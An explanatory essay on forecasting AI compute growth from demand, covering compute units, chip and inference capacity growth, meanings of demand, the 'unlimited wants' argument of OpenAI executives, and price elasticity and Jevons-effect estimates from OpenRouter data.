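# Forecasting AI compute growth from demand: the argument and the record of past infrastructure forecasts

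## What is being forecast, and what does demand mean?

AI compute is the computing capacity of the chips that train and run artificial intelligence models. Training builds a model, and inference runs the finished model to answer requests. Both use specialized processors, which companies install by the thousand in data centers. Chip factories, data centers and power stations take years to finance and build, so whoever pays for them has to forecast how much compute the world will use.

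Many AI executives and investors base their forecasts of compute growth on demand. They argue that people's appetite for intelligence has no limit, so the capacity behind AI will keep growing. Planners of power stations, fiber-optic networks and roads have made similar forecasts, and their record is one way to test this one. Any test first requires defining "compute", which covers several quantities that grow at different speeds, and "demand", which people use for anything from a wish to a signed contract.

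### The units of AI compute

The simplest measure is the number of chips. The five largest designers of AI chips had shipped about 20 million by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from the research group Epoch AI. Because chips differ greatly in performance, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was most widely used in 2023 and 2024. The conversion divides the peak number of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on low-precision numbers) a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, according to the documentation for Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many as the H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These figures are based on chip specifications, and actual performance can be much lower.

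Growth over a single quarter can differ depending on whether it is measured in chips or computing power. Google's supplier Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power in those shipments doubled because the mix had shifted toward more powerful chips.

Grid planners work in gigawatts, and two figures for the same hardware can seem to conflict. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, January 2026) puts the power needs of the world's AI chips at over 10 gigawatts, while Epoch AI's overview gives AI data centers "tens of gigawatts" by late 2025. The likely reason is that Epoch AI rates each chip by its own maximum draw, and the servers, networks and buildings around the chips roughly double the total.

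Investors count capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips, so their figures include much besides the chips. The size of a single data center can be measured in several units. Epoch AI estimates that one of the largest AI data centers, which Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle, comes to roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, 1.1 gigawatts or $35 billion.

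Tokens are a different measure because they count what compute produces. A token is a small unit of text, about three quarters of an English word, in which AI companies measure and price usage. The number of tokens a given set of chips can produce varies widely. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) modelled about 3.4 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, all serving one open model, Kimi K2.6. The chips could produce 20 billion output tokens per second when each request had 8,000 input tokens, but only 500 million, one fortieth as many, when each had 128,000.

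Two forecasters can therefore give different growth rates and both be right. Epoch AI found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months and their purchase cost every thirteen, or about 2.5-fold and 1.9-fold a year. Performance per dollar thus rose by about a third a year, which fits Epoch AI's separate estimate that chip performance per dollar doubles about every two and a half years. Power can also grow more slowly than compute. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI tripled its data center power in both 2024 and 2025, while its compute grew about fourfold each year.

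### How fast capacity is growing

*New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5-fold a year. In 2023 the rate was roughly sixfold a year, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI does not find the slowdown statistically significant. It could also be a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia's next design, Rubin, had not yet entered the company's reported sales.

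An earlier page, Epoch AI's *AI chip production*, estimates that the installed stock, meaning all the chips in place, grows 3.3-fold a year. That estimate covers a period starting in 2022, so it includes the 2023 surge. The stock and sales grow at different rates whenever growth speeds up or slows down. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. If it rose from 100 to 300, buyers added 200. If additions then grow 2.5-fold, to 500, the stock reaches 800 and has grown 2.7-fold. The stock will keep growing faster than sales for some years after sales growth slows, so a slowdown is easier to see in sales.

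A third current figure, from Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, is much higher. Capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks using software tools, grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026. Measured in 8-bit operations, capacity grew 2.6 times.

During inference, a model first processes the whole request at once, and the speed of arithmetic limits this stage. It then writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chips must fetch the model's weights (its learned numbers) and a stored record of the conversation so far from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. In Epoch AI's model, Kimi K2.6's weights take up 500 gigabytes, so a rack of 72 chips moving 576 terabytes a second needs nearly a thousandth of a second to read them once, before reading any user's record. Agents accumulate long records, so they depend on memory more than short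 chats do.

A count of operations captures newer chips' gains in arithmetic but misses their gains in memory and in the links between chips. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced an index that includes all three. For coding agents, the main measure used by Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, is how many agents a system can serve at once per megawatt of power, at set response speeds, when real coding tasks are replayed on it.

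The 4.6 figure is still new. In May 2026 Epoch AI had modelled inference capacity as growing 3.4-fold a year, with almost no difference between short and long requests. Some of the gap between the two figures presumably comes from the new measure.

### Five meanings of demand

A want is a desire for something, with no price specified. Epoch AI notes that leaders of most major AI companies have said publicly that they would like more chips than they can get. A student who would like a private tutor at every hour of the day also has a want, whether or not she could pay for one.

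Quantity demanded is how much buyers would purchase at a stated price. Nobody can observe it directly when supplies are short, so analysts estimate it, and their estimates can easily include what buyers want but would not purchase at that price. Epoch AI put possible demand for tokens "at current prices" at between 200 million and 4 billion per second. It assumed that every software engineer who uses AI daily, about 14 million people, used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. The top of the range rests on reports that some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day on tokens. If all 14 million engineers spent that much, their employers would pay more than $4 billion a day, though $300 is a ceiling for some staff at one of the world's richest companies. The upper figure is therefore closer to a want, while the lower one better fits the definition of quantity demanded because it comes from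 what Meta's employees actually used in a month.

Demand for chips is also derived demand, meaning it exists because of demand for what the chips produce. A company that buys chips is betting on how much its own customers will buy.

Utilities and property analysts see requests for capacity, which developers make by announcing a project or asking for a grid connection, often long before deciding to build. At the end of 2025, the disclosed pipeline of US data center projects stood at 241 gigawatts, up from 93 a year earlier, and 33% of it was under active development, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Newly added US data center capacity slows down considerably in Q4 2025*. Over the same year, capacity under construction in North America's primary markets fell from 6.4 to 6 gigawatts, according to figures from the property firm CBRE, which Uptime Institute's *US capacity growth stumbled in 2025*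 (2026) compares with the pipeline. The two counts cover different areas, so their ratio means little, but they moved in opposite directions. In *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems*, Xie, Kim and colleagues (2026) say it is highly uncertain how large announced projects will be, when they will be built, and even whether they will be built. They discuss deposits and minimum bills as ways for utilities to discourage speculative requests.

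A signed order commits the buyer, so it is much firmer evidence of demand than a request. Xie and colleagues describe how Meta has contracted to cover the costs of new power plants for its Hyperion campus in Louisiana, including about 2.26 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute under long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. But an order still reflects the buyer's own forecast of what its customers will want, and that forecast can be wrong even when the buyer signs in good faith.

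Actual use comes last and can trail orders by months. Epoch AI's sales figures count chips that have reached the customer, some of which still have to be installed and switched on. One measure of use is the number of tokens processed. Google recently said it was processing 1.2 billion per second. Most of them were probably input.

### Elasticity

Price elasticity is the percentage rise in quantity demanded for each one percent fall in price. Take a firm that buys 100 million tokens a month at $10 per million, a bill of $1,000. The price falls 10%, to $9. If the firm now buys 120 million tokens, 20% more, its price elasticity is 2 and its bill rises to $1,080. If it buys only 105 million, the elasticity is 0.5 and the bill drops to $945. The firm uses more tokens in both cases, but it spends more only in the first. (An elasticity above one is also, roughly, the condition for the Jevons effect,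 in which total use of a resource rises after people learn to use it more efficiently.)

Income elasticity is the percentage rise in quantity demanded for each 1% rise in the buyer's income, with the price unchanged. If the firm's income grows 10% and it buys 15% more tokens at the old price, its income elasticity is 1.5.

To forecast the number of chips from people's wants, a forecaster needs the price and income elasticities of demand, as well as forecasts of prices and incomes. None of these can be derived from the claim that people's wants are unlimited.

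### Three kinds of forecast

A demand-side forecast starts from what users will want and pay for. It typically multiplies the number of users by how heavily each one will use AI, as Epoch AI's calculation about software engineers does. Most of the uncertainty is in how heavily each person will use it.

A supply-side forecast starts from what can be built, given chips, power, construction and finance. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* reports that in 2025 the four largest chip designers took over 90% of the world's supply, by value, of high-bandwidth memory and of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processor. They can take little more from other buyers, so further growth has to come from new production lines, which a forecaster can count and whose opening dates they can estimate. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues from finance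 and construction that investors will probably raise their stakes in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and look at the returns before taking the next step. Each step takes longer as projects get bigger, so growth slows. This argument doesn't depend on an estimate of how many people want AI, although investors' returns do depend on customers.

Trend extrapolation continues a past growth rate without modelling its causes. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extends the growth of the leading machines to one that would need 9 gigawatts, about eight times the power of New Carlisle. Epoch AI projects that token capacity will grow 3.4-fold a year from 2026 to 2032, which compounds to more than 1,500-fold. This method doesn't require deciding whether demand or manufacturing capacity set the past pace, but the forecast can fail if something else starts to set it.

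In practice forecasters mix the three, and grid planners have to do so under particular time pressure. Xie and colleagues point out that a large data center can arrive within 12 to 24 months, while new generation and transmission typically take three to seven years. A utility that waits for signed orders will often start building too late, but building in response to requests may leave it with capacity that nobody pays for.

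### What a shortage reveals

Suppose the world's data centers can serve 100 units of AI work a month and nobody can add capacity before next year. At $10 a unit, buyers would take 180. If sellers hold the price at $10, they leave 80 units of demand unserved and have to ration by quota or queue. If they let the price rise, buyers drop out until, at $18, those who remain want exactly 100. If demand then doubles at every price, the world still uses 100 units, but the price rises to $36. When supply is the constraint, it determines how much people use, and more demand raises the price or lengthens the queue.

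Parts of the AI market looked like this in 2026. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, reports that chip production had become a binding constraint and that demand had exceeded many chip manufacturers' own forecasts. Epoch AI quotes an executive at the memory maker Micron describing "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in his 25 years in the industry. Anthropic cut users' quotas at peak hours.

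The size of the gap is harder to estimate. Epoch AI compares its figure of 3.4-fold growth in supply with the tokens processed by Google and by all providers together, both of which have grown about tenfold a year, and concludes that demand is probably growing faster. But processed tokens measure use, which cannot exceed supply. If tokens grew tenfold while hardware grew 3.4-fold, providers must have processed about three times as many tokens per unit of capacity, whether through smaller models, more efficient serving or less idle time. Epoch AI acknowledges that it does not know the mix of models behind the totals and that price changes affected them. Its evidence for a shortage is stronger for long requests, where the Blackwell chips fall far short of the upper estimate for programmers. For short and medium requests, the same chips could have handled every token then being processed worldwide.

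Even an accurate measurement of a shortage does not show how much would sell later at a different price. The table shows two invented markets, each with a capacity of 100 units and a current price of $10.

| Price per unit | Units demanded in market A | Units demanded in market B |
|---|---|---|
| $40 | 45 | 100 |
| $18 | 100 | 150 |
| $10 | 180 | 180 |
| $6 | 300 | 200 |

Both markets are 80 units short at $10, and their waiting lists would look identical. Builders now triple capacity to 300 units, which pays if every unit sells for at least $6. At that price, buyers in market A take all 300 units, while buyers in market B take only 200. The other 100 units in market B are overbuild, which is capacity that its owners cannot sell at a price that covers its cost.

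Yet B might have looked like the better investment beforehand. With 100 units for sale and no limit on prices, the price would have risen to $40 in B and $18 in A. The amount buyers in B wanted barely depended on price, so they would have paid $40 rather than cut back much, and they bought little more when the price fell. In a real market, the whole demand schedule also shifts during the years of construction as models improve and incomes change, so a builder has to estimate that shift as well as the response to price.

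## Do unlimited human wants imply ever more AI compute?

A builder who believed that buyers would take any amount of compute could skip most of that estimating. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, comes close to this view. At an event held by the venture capital firm Sequoia in April 2026, he said that his team had asked him how much compute to buy when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and he had answered, "All of it." In the transcript, *OpenAI's Greg Brockman* (2026), he describes the business as buying, renting or building compute and reselling it at a margin. He said the company should expand as long as the margin is positive, because "the demand for intelligence, that's unlimited."

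Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience at the Federal Reserve in July 2025 that "people seem to want unlimited stuff" (Lichtenberg 2025, *‘Intelligence too cheap to meter’ is AI’s next frontier, Sam Altman says*). He was talking about jobs, and meant that people would find new work to do for each other. That September he applied a similar idea to compute. He wrote that with 10 gigawatts, AI might find a cure for cancer or tutor every student on earth, and that nobody wants to choose between them, "so let's go build" (quoted in The Decoder, *Sam Altman says scaling up compute is the "literal key"*).

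Altman made his fullest statement in March 2026, at an infrastructure summit held by the asset manager BlackRock. In Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, he says he expects intelligence to become a utility like electricity or water, which people buy "on a meter." He would rather "flood the market" than have OpenAI run short of it, in which case, he said, either the company can't sell it, or the price climbs until only the rich can pay, or society decides centrally who gets it.

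In September 2025, Brockman said on CNBC that every person should have a dedicated GPU (graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that runs most AI), and that the world would need 10 billion of them. TechRadar's *You really want every person to have their own dedicated GPU* reports that he pictured AI working even while its users sleep. At the ratio of power to chips at Amazon's New Carlisle site, 10 billion H100s would draw about 16 terawatts, roughly four times the world's average electricity generation. Brockman doesn't expect anyone to build that many soon. In April 2026 he told taekim, in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that the industry was talking about 10 million GPUs, or 50 million, or perhaps a little more, and that billions were "not in anyone's cards." The 10 billion he wants is 200 times the 50 million he mentioned.

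None of these remarks is a complete argument, and both men have a stake in it, since OpenAI raises money to buy compute. Put together, they come to something like this:

1. People's wants have no limit.
2. AI can serve most of those wants.
3. As AI gets cheaper, people turn more of those wants into purchases.
4. The purchases pay for new computing capacity.
5. Companies can build that capacity.

Therefore AI compute will keep growing.

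Evidence about human wants is relevant only to premises 1 and 2. The other premises depend on how buyers respond to prices, how much they can spend and how fast companies can build.

### Are wants unlimited?

Economics textbooks taught the first premise, that human wants are unlimited, long before anyone applied it to AI. In *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, the University of Bath social psychologist Bain writes that a textbook by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues explains scarcity by people's "unlimited wants in a world of limited resources." A common reading is that wants are insatiable, meaning that a new want always replaces a satisfied one.

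In *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, Bain and Bongiorno (2022) asked 7,860 people to imagine their absolutely ideal life and choose how much money it would take, from $10,000 to $100 billion. In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. Between 8% and 39%, depending on the country, wanted as much money as they could get.

Economists who argue that wants are unlimited pointed to work by Richard Easterlin, who used an American survey that ran from 1975 to 1991. The survey listed ten goods, such as a vacation home and a second car, and asked people which they had and which they wanted. Easterlin concluded that as incomes rose, people went on wanting about two more of the goods than they owned. In *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, Bain and Bongiorno reanalyzed the full dataset of 11,865 people and found that people with higher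 incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants, and that many people had none. This doesn't prove much about satiation, because someone who owns all ten goods may want an eleventh. But the survey also asked broader questions, and only about half the respondents said they wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average.

Bain's essay is a polemic, and he accuses textbook authors of lying to students. But he also quotes the economics professor who rejected the second paper as a journal editor. The professor wrote that the number of economists who believe in "literal non-satiation" is "very, very small." So the first premise, taken literally, has few defenders even among economists.

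The argument about compute doesn't need human wants to be literally unlimited. One million dollars for each of the world's 8 billion people would be $8 quadrillion, roughly 70 times what the world economy produces in a year. Wealth and yearly output are different things, but the gap is so wide that it hardly matters whether wants end at $1 million, end at $10 million or never end. A proponent can say instead that people want far more than they can afford, and that this will stay true for decades. The economist John Maynard Keynes expected something close to the opposite when he predicted a 15-hour working week by about 2030. Most people with full-time jobs still work more than twice that, although many of them have little choice about their hours.

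### Wanting more and buying more

"Non-satiation" means that a person prefers one basket of goods to another if it has more of something and no less of anything else. This preference doesn't determine how much she buys, because she has a budget.

A standard textbook model makes the difference plain. Let a buyer's satisfaction be

*s* × log(AI) + (1 − *s*) × log(everything else),

where *s* is a number between 0 and 1. The logarithm never stops rising, so more AI always makes her better off, however much she already has. With an income of *M* and a price of *p* per unit of AI, she does best by spending the share *s* of her income on AI, which buys her *sM*/*p* units.

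If two people each have $4,000 a month, and *s* is 1% for one and 10% for the other, they spend $40 and $400 on AI. Both have unlimited wants, but the second brings in ten times as much revenue for a company that sells AI. If the price halves, each buys twice as many units and spends the same amount, since this model has a price elasticity of one. Their spending on AI won't grow until their incomes do. Real buyers may respond more or less strongly to price.

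Unlimited wants would determine how much AI people use only if AI were free, because only satiation would then limit use. At the BlackRock summit, Altman spoke of making intelligence "too cheap to meter" and, a few minutes later, of charging for it by use. If use is metered, budgets matter even when the price is low. He was more careful in *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, October 2025), where he tied demand to price, telling the economist Tyler Cowen that people "will always want more compute if it's cheaper."

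### Can AI serve most of what people want?

People can get enough of one thing while still wanting others. A household that can afford any amount of salt buys a few packets a year. The same may be true of some uses of ChatGPT. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded in September 2026, Brockman said it was unclear whether people who use ChatGPT in place of a search engine benefit directly from more intelligent models. If they don't, a better model gives them little reason to use more compute.

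However, AI is more like electricity than salt, because it has many uses and keeps gaining new ones. Brockman's answer to the limits of chat was to move users to agents, which could book their tickets and haircuts as well as do office work. He also said that 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week. Total use can keep growing after one use reaches its limit, as long as other uses take over, and so far they have.

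Altman himself has named wants that AI serves badly or not at all. He told Cowen that chess players care about beating the person across the board and don't mind that machines play far better. He expects AI to write poems as good as the greatest ones, but thinks readers won't care much because it matters to them that a person wrote the poem. He also thinks some patients will want a human doctor even when the AI is better. When asked which of his habits AI would change, he said that time with his family, time in nature and meals would change "almost not at all." AI may still help with these things, for example by planning a trip or checking a diagnosis, but that takes far less compute than replacing them would.

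These other wants also compete with AI for money. If AI makes legal advice and software cheap, a household may spend the savings on a bigger apartment or better concert seats. The more things people want, the more alternatives they have to spending each dollar on AI, so unlimited wants alone are no reason to expect the money to go to AI rather than to something else.

Even among wants that AI can serve, meeting one leaves less compute for the others when compute is short. OpenAI canceled Sora, its video generator, in 2026, although people wanted the videos. Brockman called the technology amazing but said that a company so short of compute had to focus and could not prioritize entertainment.

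Satisfying a given want also takes less compute over time. Altman told the BlackRock audience that the cost of getting the same answer to a hard problem had fallen about 1,000-fold between o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and GPT-5.4, roughly 16 months later. Cowen had asked him what would happen if superintelligence turned out not to need much compute. Altman agreed that people could surely make very smart models with much less, but he was betting that they would find enough new uses to need more compute anyway.

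### No limit is not a growth rate

Suppose all five premises are true. Compute then keeps growing, but the premises leave open how fast. A quantity with no upper limit can grow 5% a year, which makes it 1.6 times as large after ten years. It can also grow 500% a year, which makes it 60 million times as large. Much smaller differences in the rate matter a great deal as well. Both paths in this table rise forever:

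| Year | Growth of 26% a year | Growth of 100% a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.3 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 32 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 | 102 |

If companies built for the fast path and demand followed the slow one, 99% of their capacity would be idle in the tenth year. They would notice long before then, because 60% would already be idle by the second year. But power plants take so long to build that those started in the first year would still be opening years after the mistake was obvious.

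Growth can also continue forever while slowing down. If the world adds the same number of chips every year, the total has no limit, but its growth rate falls toward zero. "Ever more" is even compatible with a ceiling. If the total starts at 100 units and grows by 50 the next year, then 25, then 12.5, with the addition halving each year, it always rises but never reaches 200.

Unlimited wants also don't determine when demand will grow. Demand that grows without limit over 30 years can still stall for three years, which is long enough to bankrupt a company that borrowed to build. *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors* (Duprey, 2026) reports that Altman made a similar point on November 16, 2026. He said that many chipmakers expect to sell most of their output to OpenAI, Anthropic and a few others, and that OpenAI has "some limited amount of demand." He still expected the need for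 compute to grow in the long run, and doubted only whether supply and demand would match over shorter periods. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Cites AI Demand as Nvidia Prepares Results* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he said at the same event that AI revenue and demand were rising strongly.

This fits his remark about "unlimited stuff". People may want any amount of AI, but OpenAI will order a definite number of chips for 2027. If several chipmakers each plan to fill the same order, they will have more chips than they can sell, however much AI people want.

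### The limit of human attention

People have limited waking hours, which limits how much AI output they can take in. Someone who reads 250 words a minute reads between five and six tokens a second. If all 8 billion people read AI-generated text for an hour a day, they would read about 1.9 billion tokens a second, averaged over the whole day. The 3.4 million Blackwell chips in Epoch AI's model could generate more than ten times as many when requests were short, so a small part of the chips already in use could supply all of that reading.

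The real figure would be higher because demand peaks at certain hours, video takes more computing than text, the best models need more computing per token than the open model Epoch AI used, and many models write long chains of reasoning that nobody sees. These factors raise the limit but don't remove it. If AI only produced things for people to read and watch, demand for compute would eventually level off, no matter how much people wanted.

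The standard reply is that nobody has to read most of what agents write. Brockman told the Sequoia audience about an OpenAI engineer who gave a model the design for a complicated piece of systems software and went to bed. The engineer had planned to give the design to his team as a week's work. Overnight the model wrote the program, measured where it was slow and kept improving it until it was fast. The model used compute for hours but took up almost none of the engineer's attention.

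Using AI to replace labor raises the limit on demand further. An employer who pays for a working program or a processed insurance claim wants the result and doesn't care how many tokens it took. How much employers buy depends on what the work is worth to them and what it costs, so demand is limited by the amount of work worth paying for, which is far greater than the amount of text people have time to read.

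But someone usually has to check the work. Brockman compares using agents to hiring a contractor to build a house: the owner has to inspect the result and answer for any mistakes. He also told Stratechery that software engineers now work harder than ever, because any hour their agents sit idle is wasted. Suppose an engineer spends six hours a day on review, and each hour of an agent's work takes six minutes to check. She can then oversee 60 hours of agent work a day, or two and a half agents running around the clock. If checking takes only one minute, she can oversee 15 agents. Her review time still limits the total, but each hour of review now supports six times as much compute.

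So the strength of the reply depends on how much checking machines can do. When OpenAI was designing its own chip, Jalapeño, its engineers had a month left before a deadline and a set of improvements that a model had made. They let the model look for more instead of stopping to study the changes, which they read afterward. Brockman said they could do this because they had written the hardware design in a way that let them verify it, so they already knew the result was correct. Few kinds of work are that easy to verify. A lawyer who has an agent draft a contract has no such test and will probably read every clause.

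### From an argument to a forecast

To turn this argument into a forecast, a proponent has to add numbers and dates. It helps to split the total into parts:

compute in use = number of users × tasks per user × computing per task

Suppose that in one year the number of users doubles, each user gives AI five times as many tasks, and the compute needed per task falls by 75%. Compute in use then grows 2.5-fold, about the current growth rate of AI chip sales. If the compute needed per task falls by 90% instead, compute in use doesn't grow, even though AI does ten times as many tasks.

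The second case is plausible. Altman said in July 2025 that the cost of a unit of intelligence had fallen more than tenfold in each of the previous five years. Cheaper chips explain part of such a fall, and users tend to move on to harder tasks, so the computing used in a typical task falls more slowly than the cost of a fixed task. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, said in June 2026 that "we're outrunning the efficiency improvements," but a forecaster also needs to know how much faster demand is growing than efficiency.

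The number of users is easier to work with. At the event where Levie spoke, Brockman estimated that 10 to 20 million people were using agents, compared with about a billion using ChatGPT, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win*. If all of ChatGPT's users used agents as heavily as today's agent users do, the compute needed for agents would grow 50- to 100-fold. At 2.5-fold growth a year, that would take four to five years. Later users may well use agents less than the early enthusiasts do, though Brockman expects the opposite and called current use "tiny" compared with where it is going. Either way, the forecast can be tested because it specifies a number of people, an amount of use and a date.

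The forecast also depends on price. At $5 a month, a billion people might use agents as heavily as programmers do now, but only a small fraction of them might at $200. The forecaster therefore has to say what agents will cost in each year, how many people will pay that much, and whether their payments will cover the cost of the chips.

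## How much more AI do people buy when it gets cheaper?

People in the AI industry often answer this question by citing the Jevons effect, also known as the Jevons paradox. In 1865, as Fortune (2026) recounts, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that James Watt's steam engine needed less coal for a given task than earlier engines, yet coal consumption had soared. Efficient engines made steam power cheaper, so people used it for many more purposes, and the extra engines burned more coal than the better design saved.

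The story became popular in AI after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on its earlier V3. Epoch AI notes that V3 took about a tenth of the training compute of comparable models and performed at least as well as Meta's Llama 3 405B. DeepSeek's model also cost roughly a tenth of the going rate to run, according to *Photons = Tokens* (2026). Some commentators concluded that AI companies would need fewer chips. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied by invoking the Jevons paradox. In June 2026 Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, called the rise in AI spending "Jevons paradox in action."

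The effect doesn't occur everywhere. Epoch AI notes that most studies of modern energy use find that greater efficiency reduces total consumption, because people use only a little more when energy services get cheaper. Drivers of efficient cars mostly save money on fuel, but farms and cities that use water more efficiently have often ended up using more of it. The example of coal that Jevons studied is therefore a poor guide to AI without evidence on how AI buyers respond to price.

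### The condition for a Jevons effect

A common way to describe demand is

*Q* = *A* · *p*^(−*ε*),

where *Q* is the number of tokens people buy, *p* is the price of a token and *ε* is the price elasticity. *A* stands for everything else that affects demand, such as how many people use AI, how much money they have and how good the models are. Spending is price times quantity, or *A* · *p*^(1−*ε*). If the price falls to a tenth and *A* stays the same, people buy 10^*ε* times as many tokens and spend 10^(*ε*−1) times as much.

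| Price elasticity | Tokens bought after a tenfold price fall | Spending after a tenfold price fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 0.32 times |
| 0.8 | 6.3 times | 0.63 times |
| 1.0 | 10 times | unchanged |
| 1.1 | 12.6 times | 1.26 times |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 3.2 times |

When prices fall, spending rises only if the elasticity is above one. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) states the same rule for demand curves of any shape, including those whose elasticity varies with price. It adds that demand for AI inference should be elastic, "consistent with the Jevons effect," because lower prices make new applications worthwhile. But new applications also appear in the table's first row, where spending falls by two thirds. A Jevons effect requires enough new applications, and whether there are enough has to be measured.

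Spending and compute can also move in different directions. Let *k* be the amount of computing a token takes and *c* the price of a unit of computing, and suppose that tokens sell at cost, so that *p* = *kc*. The compute in use is then

*kQ* = *A* · *k*^(1−*ε*) · *c*^(−*ε*).

Suppose programmers find a way to produce tokens with a tenth of the compute. If the elasticity of demand is *ε*, people buy 10^*ε* times as many tokens, but each takes a tenth as much compute, so compute use changes by a factor of 10^(*ε*−1), as does spending. Both rise only if the elasticity is above one. If chips become ten times cheaper instead, each token takes as much compute as before, so compute use changes by a factor of 10^*ε* and rises if the elasticity is above zero.

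In practice, software and chips both lower the price at the same time. If software accounts for a fraction *f* of the price fall (measured in logarithms), a tenfold fall multiplies compute use by 10^(*ε*−*f*), so compute use rises whenever *ε* is greater than *f*. If half the fall comes from software and half from chips, an elasticity of 0.6 is enough for compute use to rise. A grid planner also has to account for energy efficiency, because chips that do ten times as much work per dollar may also do more work per watt, in which case power use grows more slowly than compute.

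All of this holds *A* fixed, but *A* has changed a lot over the past few years. Slok was commenting on figures from the firm Silicon Data, which show that the price of a token has fallen more than 90% since 2023 and that spending on language models has doubled since late 2025. The two periods don't match, but if they did, and the elasticity were 0.8, the price fall alone would have reduced spending by 37%. Spending would still have doubled if *A* had grown 3.2-fold, and it easily could have, with so many new users and better models. Rising spending and falling prices are therefore compatible with an elasticity above or below one.

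### Estimates from OpenRouter

To isolate the effect of price, economists need to see the same product sold at different prices. OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models through a single interface, comes close to providing that. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) collected OpenRouter's price and usage data to estimate how the number of tokens a provider sells in a day depends on its price.

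They used only open-source models. Anyone with enough chips can download such a model and sell access to it, which lets many companies offer the same model at different prices, whereas closed models cost nearly the same wherever they are sold. The dataset has 32,539 observations, each covering one provider's sales of one model on one day.

The simplest version compares all models and adjusts only for the date and a few features such as speed. It gave an elasticity of 0.55, which is too low because better models tend to both cost more and sell more, hiding part of the effect of price on sales. When the economists compared only providers of the same model, the elasticity rose to 1.08. A provider might still sell more because it is reliable as well as cheap, so a third version also adjusted for each provider's usual sales of a model and for anything that affected that model as a whole on a given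 day. This version gave 1.11 with a standard error of 0.22, so the true figure could plausibly be between about 0.7 and 1.5.

Demirer and colleagues read an elasticity of 1.11 as evidence against a Jevons effect in the short run, although it looks like a small one. Suppose ten companies each sell 100 million tokens of the same model a day. One cuts its price by 10% and sells 11 million more, an elasticity of 1.1. Of those, 8 million come from customers of the other nine companies, and 3 million are tokens that nobody would otherwise have bought. If all ten companies cut their prices by 10%, the switching cancels out and each sells only 3 million more, so the elasticity for the whole market is 0.3. The split between 8 and 3 is invented, but some switching is certain when the products are identical, so the market elasticity must be below 1.11.

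Even the 1.11 estimate may overstate how strongly customers respond to price. They can let OpenRouter's software pick a provider, and it favors cheap ones, so part of the measured response comes from the software and not from customers' own choices.

Demirer and colleagues allow for a Jevons effect over longer periods. Firms take time to decide whether to use AI and what for, so a price that falls year after year may bring in many new users even if a week-long dip changes little. They call their estimates preliminary. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published a version of the paper in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026. Its abstract includes the findings on prices, entry and turnover but not the elasticities or the Jevons paradox. Abstracts leave out a lot, so this doesn't suggest that they have changed their minds.

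The working paper also tracked usage around new model releases to see whether the whole market grew. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as usage of the new model rose. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was fast and cheap but not among the most capable models, seemed to add usage without taking much from other models. Only the release of xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, another fast and cheap model, clearly lifted OpenRouter's total usage above its trend. These are simple before-and-after comparisons, but they suggest that a low price can expand the market when the model is good enough for the work.

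OpenRouter's own study of 100 trillion tokens, *State of AI* (2026), similarly describes demand as inelastic overall. It also reports "some evidence" of the Jevons paradox, because people used certain very cheap models for far more tasks and consumed more tokens in total. But lower prices would increase token use at any elasticity above zero, so this finding is weaker than it sounds.

### How firm are the numbers?

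Later work on the same marketplace has found lower elasticities and shown how much the estimates depend on assumptions. Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a student thesis at New York University's business school, estimated an elasticity of 0.78 from 27 weeks of data. Companies rarely change a model's price once it is on sale, and such changes made up only 0.02% of the price variation in his data. He therefore grouped each company's models into flagship, balanced and cheap tiers and used the average price of each tier. That average changes more, but it also falls when customers switch to a cheaper model within the tier.

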